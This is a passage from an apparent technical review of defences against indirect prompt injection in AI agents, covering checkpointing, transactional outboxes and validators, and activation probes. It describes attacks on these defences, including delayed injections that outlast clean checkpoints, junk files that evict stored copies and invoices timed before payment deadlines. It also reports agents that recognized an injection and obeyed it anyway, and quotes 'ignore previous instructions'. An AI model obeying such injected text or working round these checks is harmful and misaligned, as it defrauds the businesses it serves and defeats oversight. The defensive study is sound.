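Crab takes each checkpoint while the model is working on its next response and withholds that response from the agent until the checkpoint is complete. Half of its checkpoints took 0.1 seconds or less, and 99% took no more than a second. Runs with one crash and recovery took at most 1.9% longer than runs without crashes or checkpoints. Saving everything at every step made runs take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine. All of Crab's recoveries produced correct results, but Wu, Chang and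 colleagues tested recovery from crashes, not attacks.

### Choosing the interval

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time, but each reset then discards less work. J. W. Young published the standard formula for choosing an interval that balances the two in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) give a short derivation in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*.

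Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, M the mean time between resets, T the interval between checkpoints and R the time a restore takes. Between two resets, the system takes M/T checkpoints, each costing C. The reset then discards half an interval of work on average. The lost time per reset is therefore:

(M/T) × C + T/2 + R

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T, which is −MC/T² + 1/2, equals zero. This gives Young's approximation:

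T = √(2CM)

If a checkpoint takes 2 seconds, roughly as long as in Yan's sandbox, and resets happen once an hour, the best interval between checkpoints is T = √(2 × 2 × 3,600) = 120 seconds. Each hour, the system then spends 60 seconds on 30 checkpoints and loses 60 seconds of work to the reset. Saving every 30 seconds would waste 255 seconds an hour, and saving every ten minutes would waste 312. These figures exclude restore time.

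M depends on all resets, including those caused by false alarms. If an attacker hijacks the assistant once a month but the monitor raises a false alarm every hour, M is about an hour. The assistant therefore needs more frequent checkpoints when its monitor raises more false alarms.

With DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds as C, the formula gives an interval of about nine seconds, or two to three steps at the median pace of the agents on Terminal-Bench. Since DeltaBox does this work while the agent is waiting anyway, it adds almost no delay, and the system can save after every step that changes something. Counting steps may also be more practical than counting seconds. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets users set the interval in steps, for instance every three, so that a test can resume after a crash.

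### When the newest checkpoint is contaminated

Young's formula assumes that the system detects a failure immediately, but a monitor may detect a hijacking many steps late. Suppose the accounts assistant saves its state every two minutes from 10:00, opens the fraudulent invoice at 10:01 and triggers an alarm at 10:05. The checkpoints from 10:02 and 10:04 contain the injected paragraph and perhaps the altered ledger, so only the 10:00 checkpoint is clean.

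Engineers face the same problem with computing errors that go unnoticed at first. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) explains that two checkpoints are enough if the detection delay is never longer than the interval between checkpoints. For a longer delay D and an interval T, the system needs D/T + 1 checkpoints, rounded up. If detection can take 15 minutes and the interval is two minutes, the system needs nine checkpoints.

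*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) shows that late detection adds the same average loss to every failure regardless of the checkpoint interval, so Young's formula for the best interval still holds approximately. Saxena and colleagues instead recommend an interval slightly longer than the detection delay. But their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so a delay shorter than one interval appears to add no loss. Aupy and colleagues' answer is more convincing, because the work done between the failure and the alarm is lost whatever the interval.

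In practice, detection delays rarely have a firm maximum. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean d, Aupy and colleagues show that the chance that a failure is older than all k saved checkpoints is at most:

e^(−(k − 1)T/d)

With two-minute intervals and a mean delay of five minutes, this limit is 67% for two checkpoints and 2.7% for ten. Getting it below 1% requires 13 checkpoints.

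An attacker can defeat this calculation by choosing the delay. An injected instruction might tell the assistant to do nothing unusual until the end of the month, by which time the system may have deleted every clean copy. A limit on the number of checkpoints, such as Hermes's default of 20 per project, is especially weak because ordinary work creates new checkpoints that eventually replace the clean ones. Keeping checkpoints for a set time is safer. The company could keep every checkpoint for an hour, one per hour for a day and one per day for several months. Returning to an old copy would discard more legitimate work, but a clean copy would still exist.

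### Saving before outside text arrives

A regular schedule also makes it hard to know which checkpoint is clean. Aupy and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to tell when an error occurred, and therefore which copy is the last good one. They propose running a check just before each save, which guarantees a good copy if the check catches every error. No monitor for prompt injection is that reliable. A monitor that missed the hijacking once may also approve the contaminated checkpoint, so its approval doesn't justify deleting older copies.

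An indirect prompt injection cannot influence an agent before the agent reads it, so the system can take a checkpoint just before each tool call that brings in outside content. It can label each checkpoint with the source, such as an invoice the agent is about to open. If that invoice proves malicious, the checkpoint is free of its influence, no matter when the attack is detected. The checkpoint could still contain an injection from an earlier message.

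These extra checkpoints should add little overhead. The assistant may open dozens of invoices a day, but if nothing has changed since the last checkpoint, the system only needs to add a label to the existing copy.

None of the five systems in the table saves specifically before outside text arrives. LangGraph will have a suitable checkpoint if the developer makes reading the invoice a separate operation. CrewAI's default may save nothing between the first invoice and the last if "process the week's invoices" is a single task. Hermes saves before a file write, so it can preserve the correct ledger, but by then the injected paragraph is already in the context. Cline saves after a file change, so the checkpoint that follows a hijacked edit includes the damage. An E2B developer can request a snapshot before each read, which takes about a second each time.

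### Keeping checkpoints out of the agent's reach

A hijacked agent that can edit its checkpoints can make a rollback useless, or plant the attacker's instructions in the state the defender will restore. Git normally stores its history in an ordinary folder, and Zhong and colleagues warn that an agent with access to that folder can delete or overwrite the history. A shadow repository has the same weakness if the agent's commands can reach it.

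YoloFS enforces the separation in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It runs the agent's commands in a restricted view of the disk and rejects requests from inside it to permanently approve changes or alter the access rules. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but this adds a journal entry and erases nothing, so the user can still inspect the abandoned changes.

Crab manages its checkpoints from the host machine, outside the sandbox. DeltaBox stores its file layers and memory dumps inside the agent's virtual machine, so an agent that gained administrator rights there could presumably delete them. A defender using DeltaBox would need to copy some checkpoints elsewhere.

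Secure copies take longer to make. In *CUSTOS*, dumping the memory took 65 milliseconds, but the total rose to about 1.2 seconds when the system also fingerprinted the copy, sent it to separate storage, verified it and wrote it permanently to disk. If the agent had to wait for all of this, the interval between checkpoints given by Young's formula for hourly resets would rise from about 22 seconds to 94. The system could do most of the work in the background, but an agent hijacked in the meantime might reach the copy before it was secure.

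An agent can also destroy checkpoints indirectly, by filling the space reserved for them. Hermes limits its checkpoint store to 500 MB by default. If a store deletes its oldest copies when it reaches such a limit, a hijacked agent can make it delete the clean ones by writing enough junk files. Defenders can prevent this by reserving space for older checkpoints and pausing the agent when the remaining space runs out.

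## Holding outward actions until they have been checked

Restoring a checkpoint cannot recall an email that the accounts assistant has already sent, and holding every email for ten minutes helps only if the hijacking is detected within that time. Transactional execution instead holds the assistant's actions until they have been checked. The assistant edits a private copy of the ledger, known as shadow state, while its payments and emails wait in an outbox. A validator then checks the edits, payments and emails together before the surrounding program releases any of them. The validator can be a set of rules, another language model or a person.

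Examining everything together matters because each step of an attack often looks harmless on its own. The assistant has good reasons to read the supplier file and to send email, but emailing the file's contents to a stranger is harmful.

### From database transactions to GoEX

Databases have long handled related changes this way. A transfer between two accounts takes money from one and adds it to the other, and the bank must not record only one of these changes. The database therefore groups them into a transaction and hides them from other users until it commits both together. If either change fails, it discards both.

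This works badly for a task that takes hours, because other users may have to wait for the data it is using. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long transaction into short ones that commit immediately. Each short transaction has a compensating action to run if a later transaction fails. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the compensating action needs its own permissions, can itself fail, and may not reverse every consequence.

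*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to language models. It acted first and let the user check the outcome afterward, on the theory that people can judge a result more easily than code. For a database, it could keep the transaction open until the user approved it, which guarantees a clean undo but makes other users wait. It could instead commit at once and have the language model write a command to reverse the change, which might not work. It had no way to undo a sent email, so it limited the damage by giving the agent credentials only for services that the user's request mentioned. That does little to protect the accounts assistant from a hijacking, because it needs email and payments for its ordinary work.

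Later systems hold back actions that they cannot undo. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Atomix*, using 500 trials in which a fault, such as a timeout or a failed tool, meant that a planned message should not go out. With saga-style compensation, 400 of the messages went out anyway. With Atomix, which holds each message until the whole transaction can commit, none did. Both methods delivered all 500 messages in matching trials without faults. But Atomix depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the messaging tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. The trials simulated ordinary failures, not attacks.

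### How Cordon works

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The system sits between the agent and its tools and handles each task in three phases.

In the prepare phase, the agent works as usual, but Cordon redirects its actions. File writes and deletions go to the shadow copy. Later reads come from that copy, so the agent sees its own changes while everyone else sees the original. Emails, network requests and other outward actions go to the outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results that led to it and whether the agent has authority to send it.

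Cordon also records which results derive from which by giving each tool result an identifier and adding a link whenever a later step uses that result. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs containing a secret key, summarizes them and drafts a message to a Slack channel. The links then run from the logs to the summary to the message. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key would miss an encoded version, but the links would still connect the message to the logs.

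In the validate phase, Cordon examines the links, the file changes, the outbox and the agent's permissions together and applies nine rules. For example, no chain of links may lead from a secret to an unauthorized destination, and untrusted input cannot by itself justify changing a sensitive file. A person's approval covers only one action, one destination and one period of time.

In the final phase, Cordon either commits or aborts. Committing copies the shadow changes to the real files and releases the approved actions from the outbox, while aborting discards both. Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing as:

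commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and the arrow means that Cordon may commit it only if all three conditions on the right hold. The transaction must be valid under the constraints Cₜ, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at that moment. Its external effects, E, must still be in the outbox. Cordon must still be able to reverse the transaction's file writes, W, and deletions, D. A program can look up whether an email is still in the outbox or a file still has a saved copy, but checking validity takes judgment, so an attacker would target that check.

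An attacker could also target the links between actions and the data that influenced them. Cordon can see that a command used a certain file, but a language model reads all earlier results in a single context, and any of them may have shaped the email it writes next. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing individual values through a model as an open problem. A defender can assume that everything the agent does after reading an invoice derives from it, which would flag nearly every action, or look for matching text, which misses anything the agent rewords. Asking the agent to declare its sources is no better. In tests reported by *MemTX* (2026), GPT-5.5 copied private content into a shared summary without declaring where it came from, which left no declared source to check.

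### What Cordon's tests measured

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk. Each workflow led an agent toward a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. The existing defenses, adapted for the test, stopped it in 14 workflows, missed it in 26 and detected it only afterward in five. Cordon intercepted the harmful action in all 45 workflows before it was committed.

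In one workflow, the agent read a setup note and ran a helper command that looked routine but added data to an SSH configuration file. Inspecting only the request would not reveal this change. Cordon ran the command on the shadow copy, found the change to the sensitive file and blocked it.

The perfect score is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but weaker evidence that it would withstand an attacker. Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves, around the kind of harm that Cordon's rules define, and tested each existing defense on only five of them. They report no tests with an attacker who revised the attacks after seeing Cordon's decisions. Every workflow was risky, so the test also couldn't measure a false-positive rate. Cordon did not seem to hinder the agent on harmless tasks. The agent's score rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark,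 which Chen and colleagues attribute to chance, and stayed at 100% on part of Terminal-Bench.

Cordon's rollback is quick because most of the work happens beforehand. In 15 trials with scripted failures, discarding the staged changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, a figure that covers only actions Cordon was still holding. The whole recovery, which included running the failed step and checking that the task could resume, took 178.95 milliseconds. Recovery using an ordinary Git command to restore files took about 100 milliseconds, but it left a median of 73 differences behind and the task never resumed correctly, whereas with Cordon it always did.

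Surprisingly, Cordon reduced average task time by 24.6% to 27.9%, depending on how the approver responded and excluding the time spent waiting for approval. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to stopping harmful workflows early. If so, a company whose invoices are almost all legitimate should not expect the same reduction. The explanation also seems incomplete, because the agent made the fewest model calls when the approver agreed to everything (119, compared with 162 without Cordon).

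Including the wait reverses most of the gain:

| Approver's response | Average task time | Change from no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, no approvals | 25.55 s | – |
| Approves everything | 31.35 s | +22.7% |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | +21.8% |
| Rejects risky actions | 23.64 s | −7.5% |

Judging by the two sets of figures, the approver who agreed to everything added 12 to 13 seconds per task, with one approval in each. A real approver, such as a bookkeeper who is at lunch, could delay a task by an hour. An approver who agrees to everything would presumably also release the harmful action, so "intercepted" here means that Cordon paused the action in time for someone to refuse it.

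### Other ways to hold and check

Hempel and colleagues' Kairos, from October 2026, checks an agent's outward actions at the edge of a virtual machine. Tool calls and agent-written scripts both reach that edge as file operations and network requests, so an agent cannot avoid the check by writing its own program. A fixed policy releases most actions immediately and refuses a few. Kairos holds the uncertain ones where it can, lets the agent continue, and later uses a language model to release or refuse them.

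The delay can expose an attack that nobody could have recognized at the start. In Hempel and colleagues' example, a coding agent reads a guide with instructions to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to Git. Many legitimate guides include similar instructions, so Kairos holds the script in the shadow copy. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside destination. The policy blocks the transmission, and the validator then has good reason to discard the script.

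The evidence for Kairos is stronger than for Cordon because Hempel and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that other researchers built. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. Refusing every uncertain action instead of holding it gave similar security but cut harmless task completion to 42.7%. The validator wrongly refused one action in the harmless runs. These tests used simulated tools rather than the virtual machine, and GPT-4.1 is far behind current models.

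*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) holds the agent's plans until they have been checked. One language model derives constraints from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything from outside. For a request to book travel, the constraints might allow payments to merchants but not to individuals. The agent then proposes several possible sequences of actions, and a verifier, also a language model, rejects any that break the constraints or do not serve the request. After a rejection, the agent tries another sequence.

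Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on 959 attacks of their own, in which the attacker controls a tool's description, output or error messages. Attack success fell from 73.83% to 8.13% with Qwen3-max and from 58.92% to 11.99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing the verifier raised the Qwen3-max figure to 45.05%, so most of the protection depends on it. With VIGIL, Gemini's completion rate on harmless tasks also dropped from 65.31% to 40.82%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fixed constraints work poorly for open-ended tasks, because the agent may only discover what it needs to do as it works.

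*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) uses the same mechanism to prevent mistakes. Its data-analysis agent works in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. It keeps a cycle's file changes only if they pass validation. Otherwise it discards them, along with its memory of the failed attempt, and retries up to twice. The validator checks for program errors, asks a language model to review the work, and uses a small model to measure how strongly the evidence supports each decision.

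On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running on the same Qwen model, but it took more than twice as many coding steps. Letting failed attempts affect later work lowered its score on one group of tasks from 90.0% to 78.3%. Sun and colleagues did not test the agent against attacks, and their validator seems poorly suited to them because a forged notice of new bank details would count as strong evidence for paying the attacker.

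| System | What it holds | What validates it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | File changes and outward actions from a whole task | Rules applied to linked results, with human approval | 45 risky workflows, built by the researchers | Intercepted all 45 |
| Kairos | Uncertain file changes, and requests that can wait for a reply | Fixed policy, then a language model | 629 AgentDojo attacks | Attack success 47.0% → 2.7% |
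| VIGIL | Proposed sequences of actions | Language model with constraints from the user's request | 959 tool attacks, built by the researchers | Attack success 73.83% → 8.13% with Qwen3-max |
| Agentic Transaction | File changes from one cycle of work | Program errors, a small model's confidence and a language model's review | 104 data-science tasks without attacks | Task score 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code |

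### Checking the result as well as the request

VIGIL's verifier works from a description of each action, whereas Cordon can run a local action on the shadow copy and inspect what it did. This matters when an action has effects that its description leaves out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a legitimate command to mark an invoice as paid in a database. The database reports success, but a trigger, a small program that runs automatically after certain changes, also inserts a notification that nobody approved.

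EffectMatch, a system from Zhang and colleagues, requires the company's application to list in advance exactly which changes it approves. It then runs the command inside an open database transaction, lists every resulting change and commits only if the two lists match. In one test, the researchers made 38 pairs of tasks that looked identical beforehand, but one task in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging from the requests, could only approve both tasks in a pair or withhold both. It approved eight pairs and withheld 30, so it let through eight hidden effects and blocked 30 legitimate tasks. Comparing the actual changes with the approved ones gave the right answer for every task.

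This precision requires someone to specify the correct result before the agent starts, using information the agent cannot alter. That is practical for a task like "mark this invoice as paid" but hard for one like "sort out the problem with this supplier". If the company takes the approved account number from a forged invoice, a payment to the attacker will pass EffectMatch's check.

An approval can also become outdated while an action waits. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the company blocks a supplier after approving its payment, so EffectMatch rechecks the current state just before committing. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) likewise requires a successful check to remain valid until the action takes effect.

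### Actions that cannot wait

An agent takes some actions only to get a reply it needs before it can continue, such as looking up an exchange rate on a website. These requests cannot be held for an hour, so Kairos has to check them before sending them, without the evidence that later steps would provide. This is a weakness because such requests can leak secrets, as in the ShadowLeak attack. A defender can restrict them to approved sites.

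For other actions, the program can give the agent a stand-in reply. Atomix tells the agent that its email is in a queue, which is true and usually enough. A payment is harder, because the bank's reply may contain a reference number that the agent needs for the ledger and the supplier's confirmation. An invented number would put false information in both. Kairos is designed to contain this problem by settling the held action before anything based on a stand-in reply can leave the system. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) avoids the problem. In its design, a cheaper model drafts several steps for a stronger one to check, and the draft stops at the first action that would change anything, because every later step would depend on the outcome.

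If the validator refuses a held action, the agent may still treat it as done. Kairos cannot edit the agent's context, so it sends a notice that the action did not take place. The notice only partly works. On a set of open-ended tasks under attack, agents that continued past one held action retained 90% of their usual success, but those that continued past two or more retained 62%. A defender who controls the agent's context could instead roll it back to just before the stand-in reply.

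Holding every action is often impractical, so some systems let recoverable actions through and reverse them later if necessary. Atomix books hotels and flights immediately, because the traveler needs real confirmations, and cancels them if the trip falls through. A cancellation may incur a fee or fail, in which case Atomix reports the problem to a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may also require changes to another's.

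Even a release the validator has approved can fail partway through. A program can commit two changes to one database together, but it cannot do the same with a bank payment and an email. If the payment goes out and the email then fails, Atomix can only retry and record what happened. If the bank's reply is lost, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. EffectMatch marks such an outcome as uncertain and blocks the steps that depend on it, which avoids paying twice.

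### When the validator approves the attack

Because a validator has to read some of the attacker's text, it can be fooled along with the agent. Hempel and colleagues also tested Kairos against an attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds. Attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defense. This attacker learned only whether each attempt worked, so an attacker who knew how the validator worked could probably succeed more often.

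The attacks that still succeeded exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, because the validator then treated the document's instructions as the user's own. For example, a bookkeeper might ask an assistant to "process the week's invoices". Invoices legitimately specify whom to pay, how much and when, so a validator that checks whether a payment follows from the bookkeeper's request may well approve payment of a forged invoice.

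Firm rules help because the language model in Kairos can decide only on actions that the policy leaves open and can never release one that a rule forbids. The company could forbid any email that contains the supplier list, or any payment to an account that nobody has confirmed by phone. Hempel and colleagues used no such rules in their tests, to avoid tailoring the defense to attacks they already knew about, but a real company has no reason to leave them out.

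### The accounts assistant's outbox

The company first has to decide how much work belongs in one transaction. If it treats the week's invoices as one transaction, a single suspicious invoice delays every payment. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend limiting each transaction to the smallest group of actions that have to succeed or fail together. For the assistant, that group is the ledger entry, payment and confirmation email for one invoice.

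Even when each invoice is a separate transaction, the assistant's context carries over from one to the next. An injection in the seventh invoice could make the assistant alter the payment for the eighth, and a validator that looked only at the eighth transaction might miss the cause. Starting each invoice with a fresh context would prevent this, but the assistant's instructions would have to be repeated each time.

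Suppose, as before, that queued payments go to the bank at 6 p.m. and ordinary emails wait ten minutes. The company might then hold the assistant's actions as follows:

| Action | What it waits for | Typical delay | What the bookkeeper notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the ledger | Validation of that invoice | Under a minute | The entry appears when the invoice is finished |
| Pay the account on file | A final check before the bank run | Until 6 p.m. | Usually nothing |
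| Pay a new account | A call to the phone number on file | Hours, or until the next working day | A call to make and perhaps a late payment |
| Ask a supplier about a missing detail | Validation and the ten-minute hold | About ten minutes | A slightly slower answer |
| Confirm a payment to a supplier | The bank's acceptance of the payment | Until after 6 p.m. | Suppliers hear in the evening |
| Send the supplier list to an outsider | Nothing, because a rule forbids it | Never leaves | An alert naming the invoice |
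| Fetch a web page | Nothing, because the assistant needs the reply | None | A refusal if the site is not on the approved list |

Confirmation emails now wait much longer than ten minutes, because otherwise the assistant could tell a supplier at 10:15 that the money was on its way and the company could cancel the payment that afternoon. Colleagues may also edit the real ledger while the assistant works on its copy, so the program has to check for conflicts before it commits an entry.

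In the earlier fraudulent invoice example, the assistant writes the attacker's account number into the shadow ledger and puts the payment and an email containing the supplier list in the outbox. The rule against sending the list blocks the email, and the company can treat the attempt as an alarm and discard the whole transaction. If the injection had asked only for the payment, it would not have triggered this alarm. The payment would still wait for the phone call, and the bookkeeper would learn from the real supplier that its bank details had not changed.

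With a fixed 6 p.m. deadline, other monitors have eight hours to raise an alarm if the assistant processes an invoice at 10 a.m., but only five minutes if it processes one at 5:55 p.m. An attacker who knows the schedule could time an invoice to arrive just before the deadline. Moving anything the assistant queues after 5 p.m. to the next day's bank run would guarantee the monitors at least an hour.

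## Activation monitors: reading the model's internal states

An outbox delays the assistant's actions, but the hijacking still has to be detected before the delay ends. One way to detect it is with an activation monitor, which reads the model's internal numerical states. These states change when the accounts assistant reads the fraudulent invoice, before it writes a word or calls a tool, so the monitor could let the surrounding program stop the assistant before its next action.

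### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, using the lists of earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The hidden state of the last input token is especially useful to a monitor because the model uses it to choose the first token of its reply, so it should carry some trace of what the model is about to do.

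That trace is usually spread across many of the numbers. To find it, researchers train a linear probe, which is one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

z = w · h + b

It then turns z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), and the probe had weights (2, 1, 1.5) and a constant of −1. Then z = 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, and p is 88%.

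To choose the probe's weights, researchers record hidden states from many runs, label each one (for instance, "injection" or "no injection"), and let a program adjust the weights until p is high for one label and low for the other. The model does not change. It computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe adds only a few thousand multiplications to each step. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, so what it detects depends on the labels and examples.

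### What an alarm can mean

A probe might detect that the agent has read injected text, that the text has influenced the agent, or that the agent is about to take a harmful action. Researchers often report all three as "detecting prompt injection", but each calls for a different response.

If the assistant reads a poisoned invoice and ignores the hidden paragraph, it needs no reset. The company might want to quarantine the invoice, but rolling back the assistant would only discard good work. Resetting whenever injected text appears would also let attackers easily stop the assistant, since anyone can send it an invoice containing "ignore previous instructions". A reset should therefore depend on evidence that the assistant has been swayed or is about to do harm. Most existing probes detect only the presence of injected text, which is the easiest condition to label because researchers insert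 the text themselves.

### Comparing states before and after reading

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, an early activation monitor for prompt injection in applications that answer a request using a retrieved document. TaskTracker records the model's hidden state after the user's request and again after the request and the document together. Subtracting the first state from the second removes much of what they have in common, such as the topic of the request. If the document has added a new task, the difference should show it.

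To make the states easier to compare, the researchers ended each input by asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. They recorded the hidden state at that point, so the model didn't have to generate an answer. They trained a linear probe on the differences between states, using paragraphs from a question-answering dataset with and without an inserted task. The inserted training tasks were harmless, such as trivia questions, but the probe still scored an AUROC above 0.99 on six models when the test documents contained malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

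TaskTracker's labels mark whether a document contains an inserted task, but its scores also depend on how the model treats the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that a question phrased as a direct instruction triggered the probe more than the same question did when it occurred naturally in a passage. Telling the model that the document contained instructions it should ignore greatly weakened the signal. These results are encouraging for a defender who wants to know whether an agent has been swayed, but the experiments used a single request followed by a document, whereas an agent reads many documents and acts between them.

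### Probes for agents

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes for multi-step agents. They ran eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo. Each time an agent was about to respond, they recorded its hidden state and labeled it positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent then obeyed it.

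The researchers trained each probe on 8 combinations of application, attack and developer's instructions, and tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported results from the layer that scored best on the test. The signal was strongest just before the agent began its reply and weaker after it had written a tool call, so a monitor should read the state as early as possible.

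The probes often detected an injection that the agent then obeyed. Dong and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning at 634 moments when a probe had correctly raised an alarm. In one common kind of failure, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. In another, the agent recognized the risk and acted on the injection anyway.

The researchers used the probes to trigger a defense called AGRI. When the probe's probability exceeds 0.5, the surrounding program inserts a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the model's reasoning, on that turn and the next three. On some of the hardest AgentDojo attacks, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

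Most of that protection comes from the inserted reasoning. With gpt-oss-20b, attack success fell from 44.0% to 7.0% whether the program inserted the passage at every turn or only after an alarm. Waiting for the probe's alarm let the agent complete more harmless tasks. It completed 70.6% of them without a defense, 66.8% with the probe deciding when to insert the passage and 56.0% with the passage at every turn. AGRI can tolerate false alarms because each one adds only a few sentences of reasoning, whereas a false alarm that triggers a reset is much more disruptive.

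### Telling resisted attacks from successful ones

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses the model's attention, instead of its hidden states, to try to predict whether an injection will work. Each layer of a model has several attention heads. When a head updates a token's hidden state, it distributes weights that add up to 1 over that token and the earlier ones, and draws more information from tokens with larger weights.

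For each head, BASIS compares the weight on the developer's instructions with the weight on outside data, as seen from the last input token:

ρ = instructions / (instructions + data)

If a head in the accounts assistant puts 0.3 of its weight on the instructions, 0.6 on an invoice and 0.1 on formatting markers, then ρ is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. A low ratio means the head is drawing mostly on the invoice. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) BASIS feeds the ratios for all heads into two linear probes. One predicts whether the data contains an injection, and the other whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both predictions are positive.

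This requires a new measure of error. An ordinary false-positive rate counts only rejections of clean inputs, but Qin and colleagues also count rejections of inputs containing an injection the model would have resisted. If the assistant would resist 96 of 100 poisoned invoices, a detector that rejects all 100 makes 96 errors by this measure. In tests on four tasks and six open models, BASIS greatly reduced these needless rejections while still detecting nearly all injections.

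The second probe, which predicts whether an attack will succeed, is more useful for deciding when to reset an agent. But a developer needs examples of successful attacks to train it, and few attacks succeed against the best models. At GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% failure rate, 10,000 test attacks would yield about 21 examples. The developer would also have to collect new examples after each update to the model, because an attack that worked on the old version might fail on the new one.

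### Detecting access to a secret

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) presents CIFT, a probe that looks for signs that a model is about to reveal a password or other credential from its context. An output filter can search for the credential, but an attacker can ask for it in an encoded form that the filter won't recognize. CIFT reads the model's hidden states before it produces any output, so the encoding matters less.

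CIFT reads the model's hidden states at the end of the input, where they can reflect both the credential and the attacker's text. It can't use the state at the credential itself because a model processes tokens in order, so if the credential comes first, the attacker's text can't affect that state. CIFT takes the states from the last quarter of the layers and measures how far each one is from the average for 500 harmless prompts. To calculate this distance, it finds how many standard deviations each number in the state is from its average, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. A small neural network then combines the distances from all these layers.

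On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIFT scored an AUROC of 0.998 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Four detectors that read the model's output scored between 0.73 and 0.90. In a combined test on attacks from public benchmarks, CIFT caught 88% at the same false-positive rate, a good result but weaker than readers might expect from an AUROC of 0.998.

Chauhan and Revankar say these results come from a controlled laboratory setting in which they knew where the credentials were. The experiments also separated prompts that seek credentials from prompts that don't, so CIFT may be detecting the attacker's request as much as the model's response to it. The most serious gap is that the system doesn't cover credentials sent in the arguments of a tool call. Agents mostly use credentials that way, and the accounts assistant would also leak the supplier list through a tool call. The same paper tests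 planted fake credentials, or canaries, which don't require access to the model.

### Adding up changes over a run

The monitors described so far score one moment at a time, but an attack may unfold over several steps that each change the agent only a little. DART, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (September 2026), adds up these changes.

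DART divides a run into segments. Each segment is a new piece of text, such as a user's message or a tool result, together with whatever the agent wrote since the previous segment. Let h₀ be the hidden state after the developer's instructions alone, and hᵢ₊₁ the state after segment i. The effect of segment i is the change in state:

δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ

To turn this change into a score, the researchers calculate the average change in attacked runs and subtract the average change in harmless ones. The result, w, is the direction in which attacks tend to push the state. The score of a segment measures how far it moves the state in that direction:

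rᵢ = δᵢ · w

DART keeps a running total of the scores. When it adds them, all the states between the first and the last cancel out:

Aₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · w

Several small pushes can therefore raise an alarm as easily as one large push. But a later segment that pushes the state the other way lowers the total, so it could hide an earlier injection.

### Removing the drift of ordinary work

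A simple total works badly because harmless segments also move the state. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and w was (−2, 5). An ordinary invoice that changes the state by (3, 0) would score −6, and a poisoned invoice that changes it by (1, 2) would score 8. After five ordinary invoices and a poisoned one, the total would be −30 + 8 = −22. The total was already higher than that after the first invoice, at −6, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag a harmless invoice.

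Real models have this problem too. In a diagnostic test on Qwen3-8B, harmless segments scored about −6 on average, and the running total peaked at the first segment in all 40 attacked runs. The AUROC was 0.409, worse than chance.

DART removes the part of w that lies along the average harmless change. If d is that average, scaled to length 1, the corrected direction is:

u = w − (w · d)d

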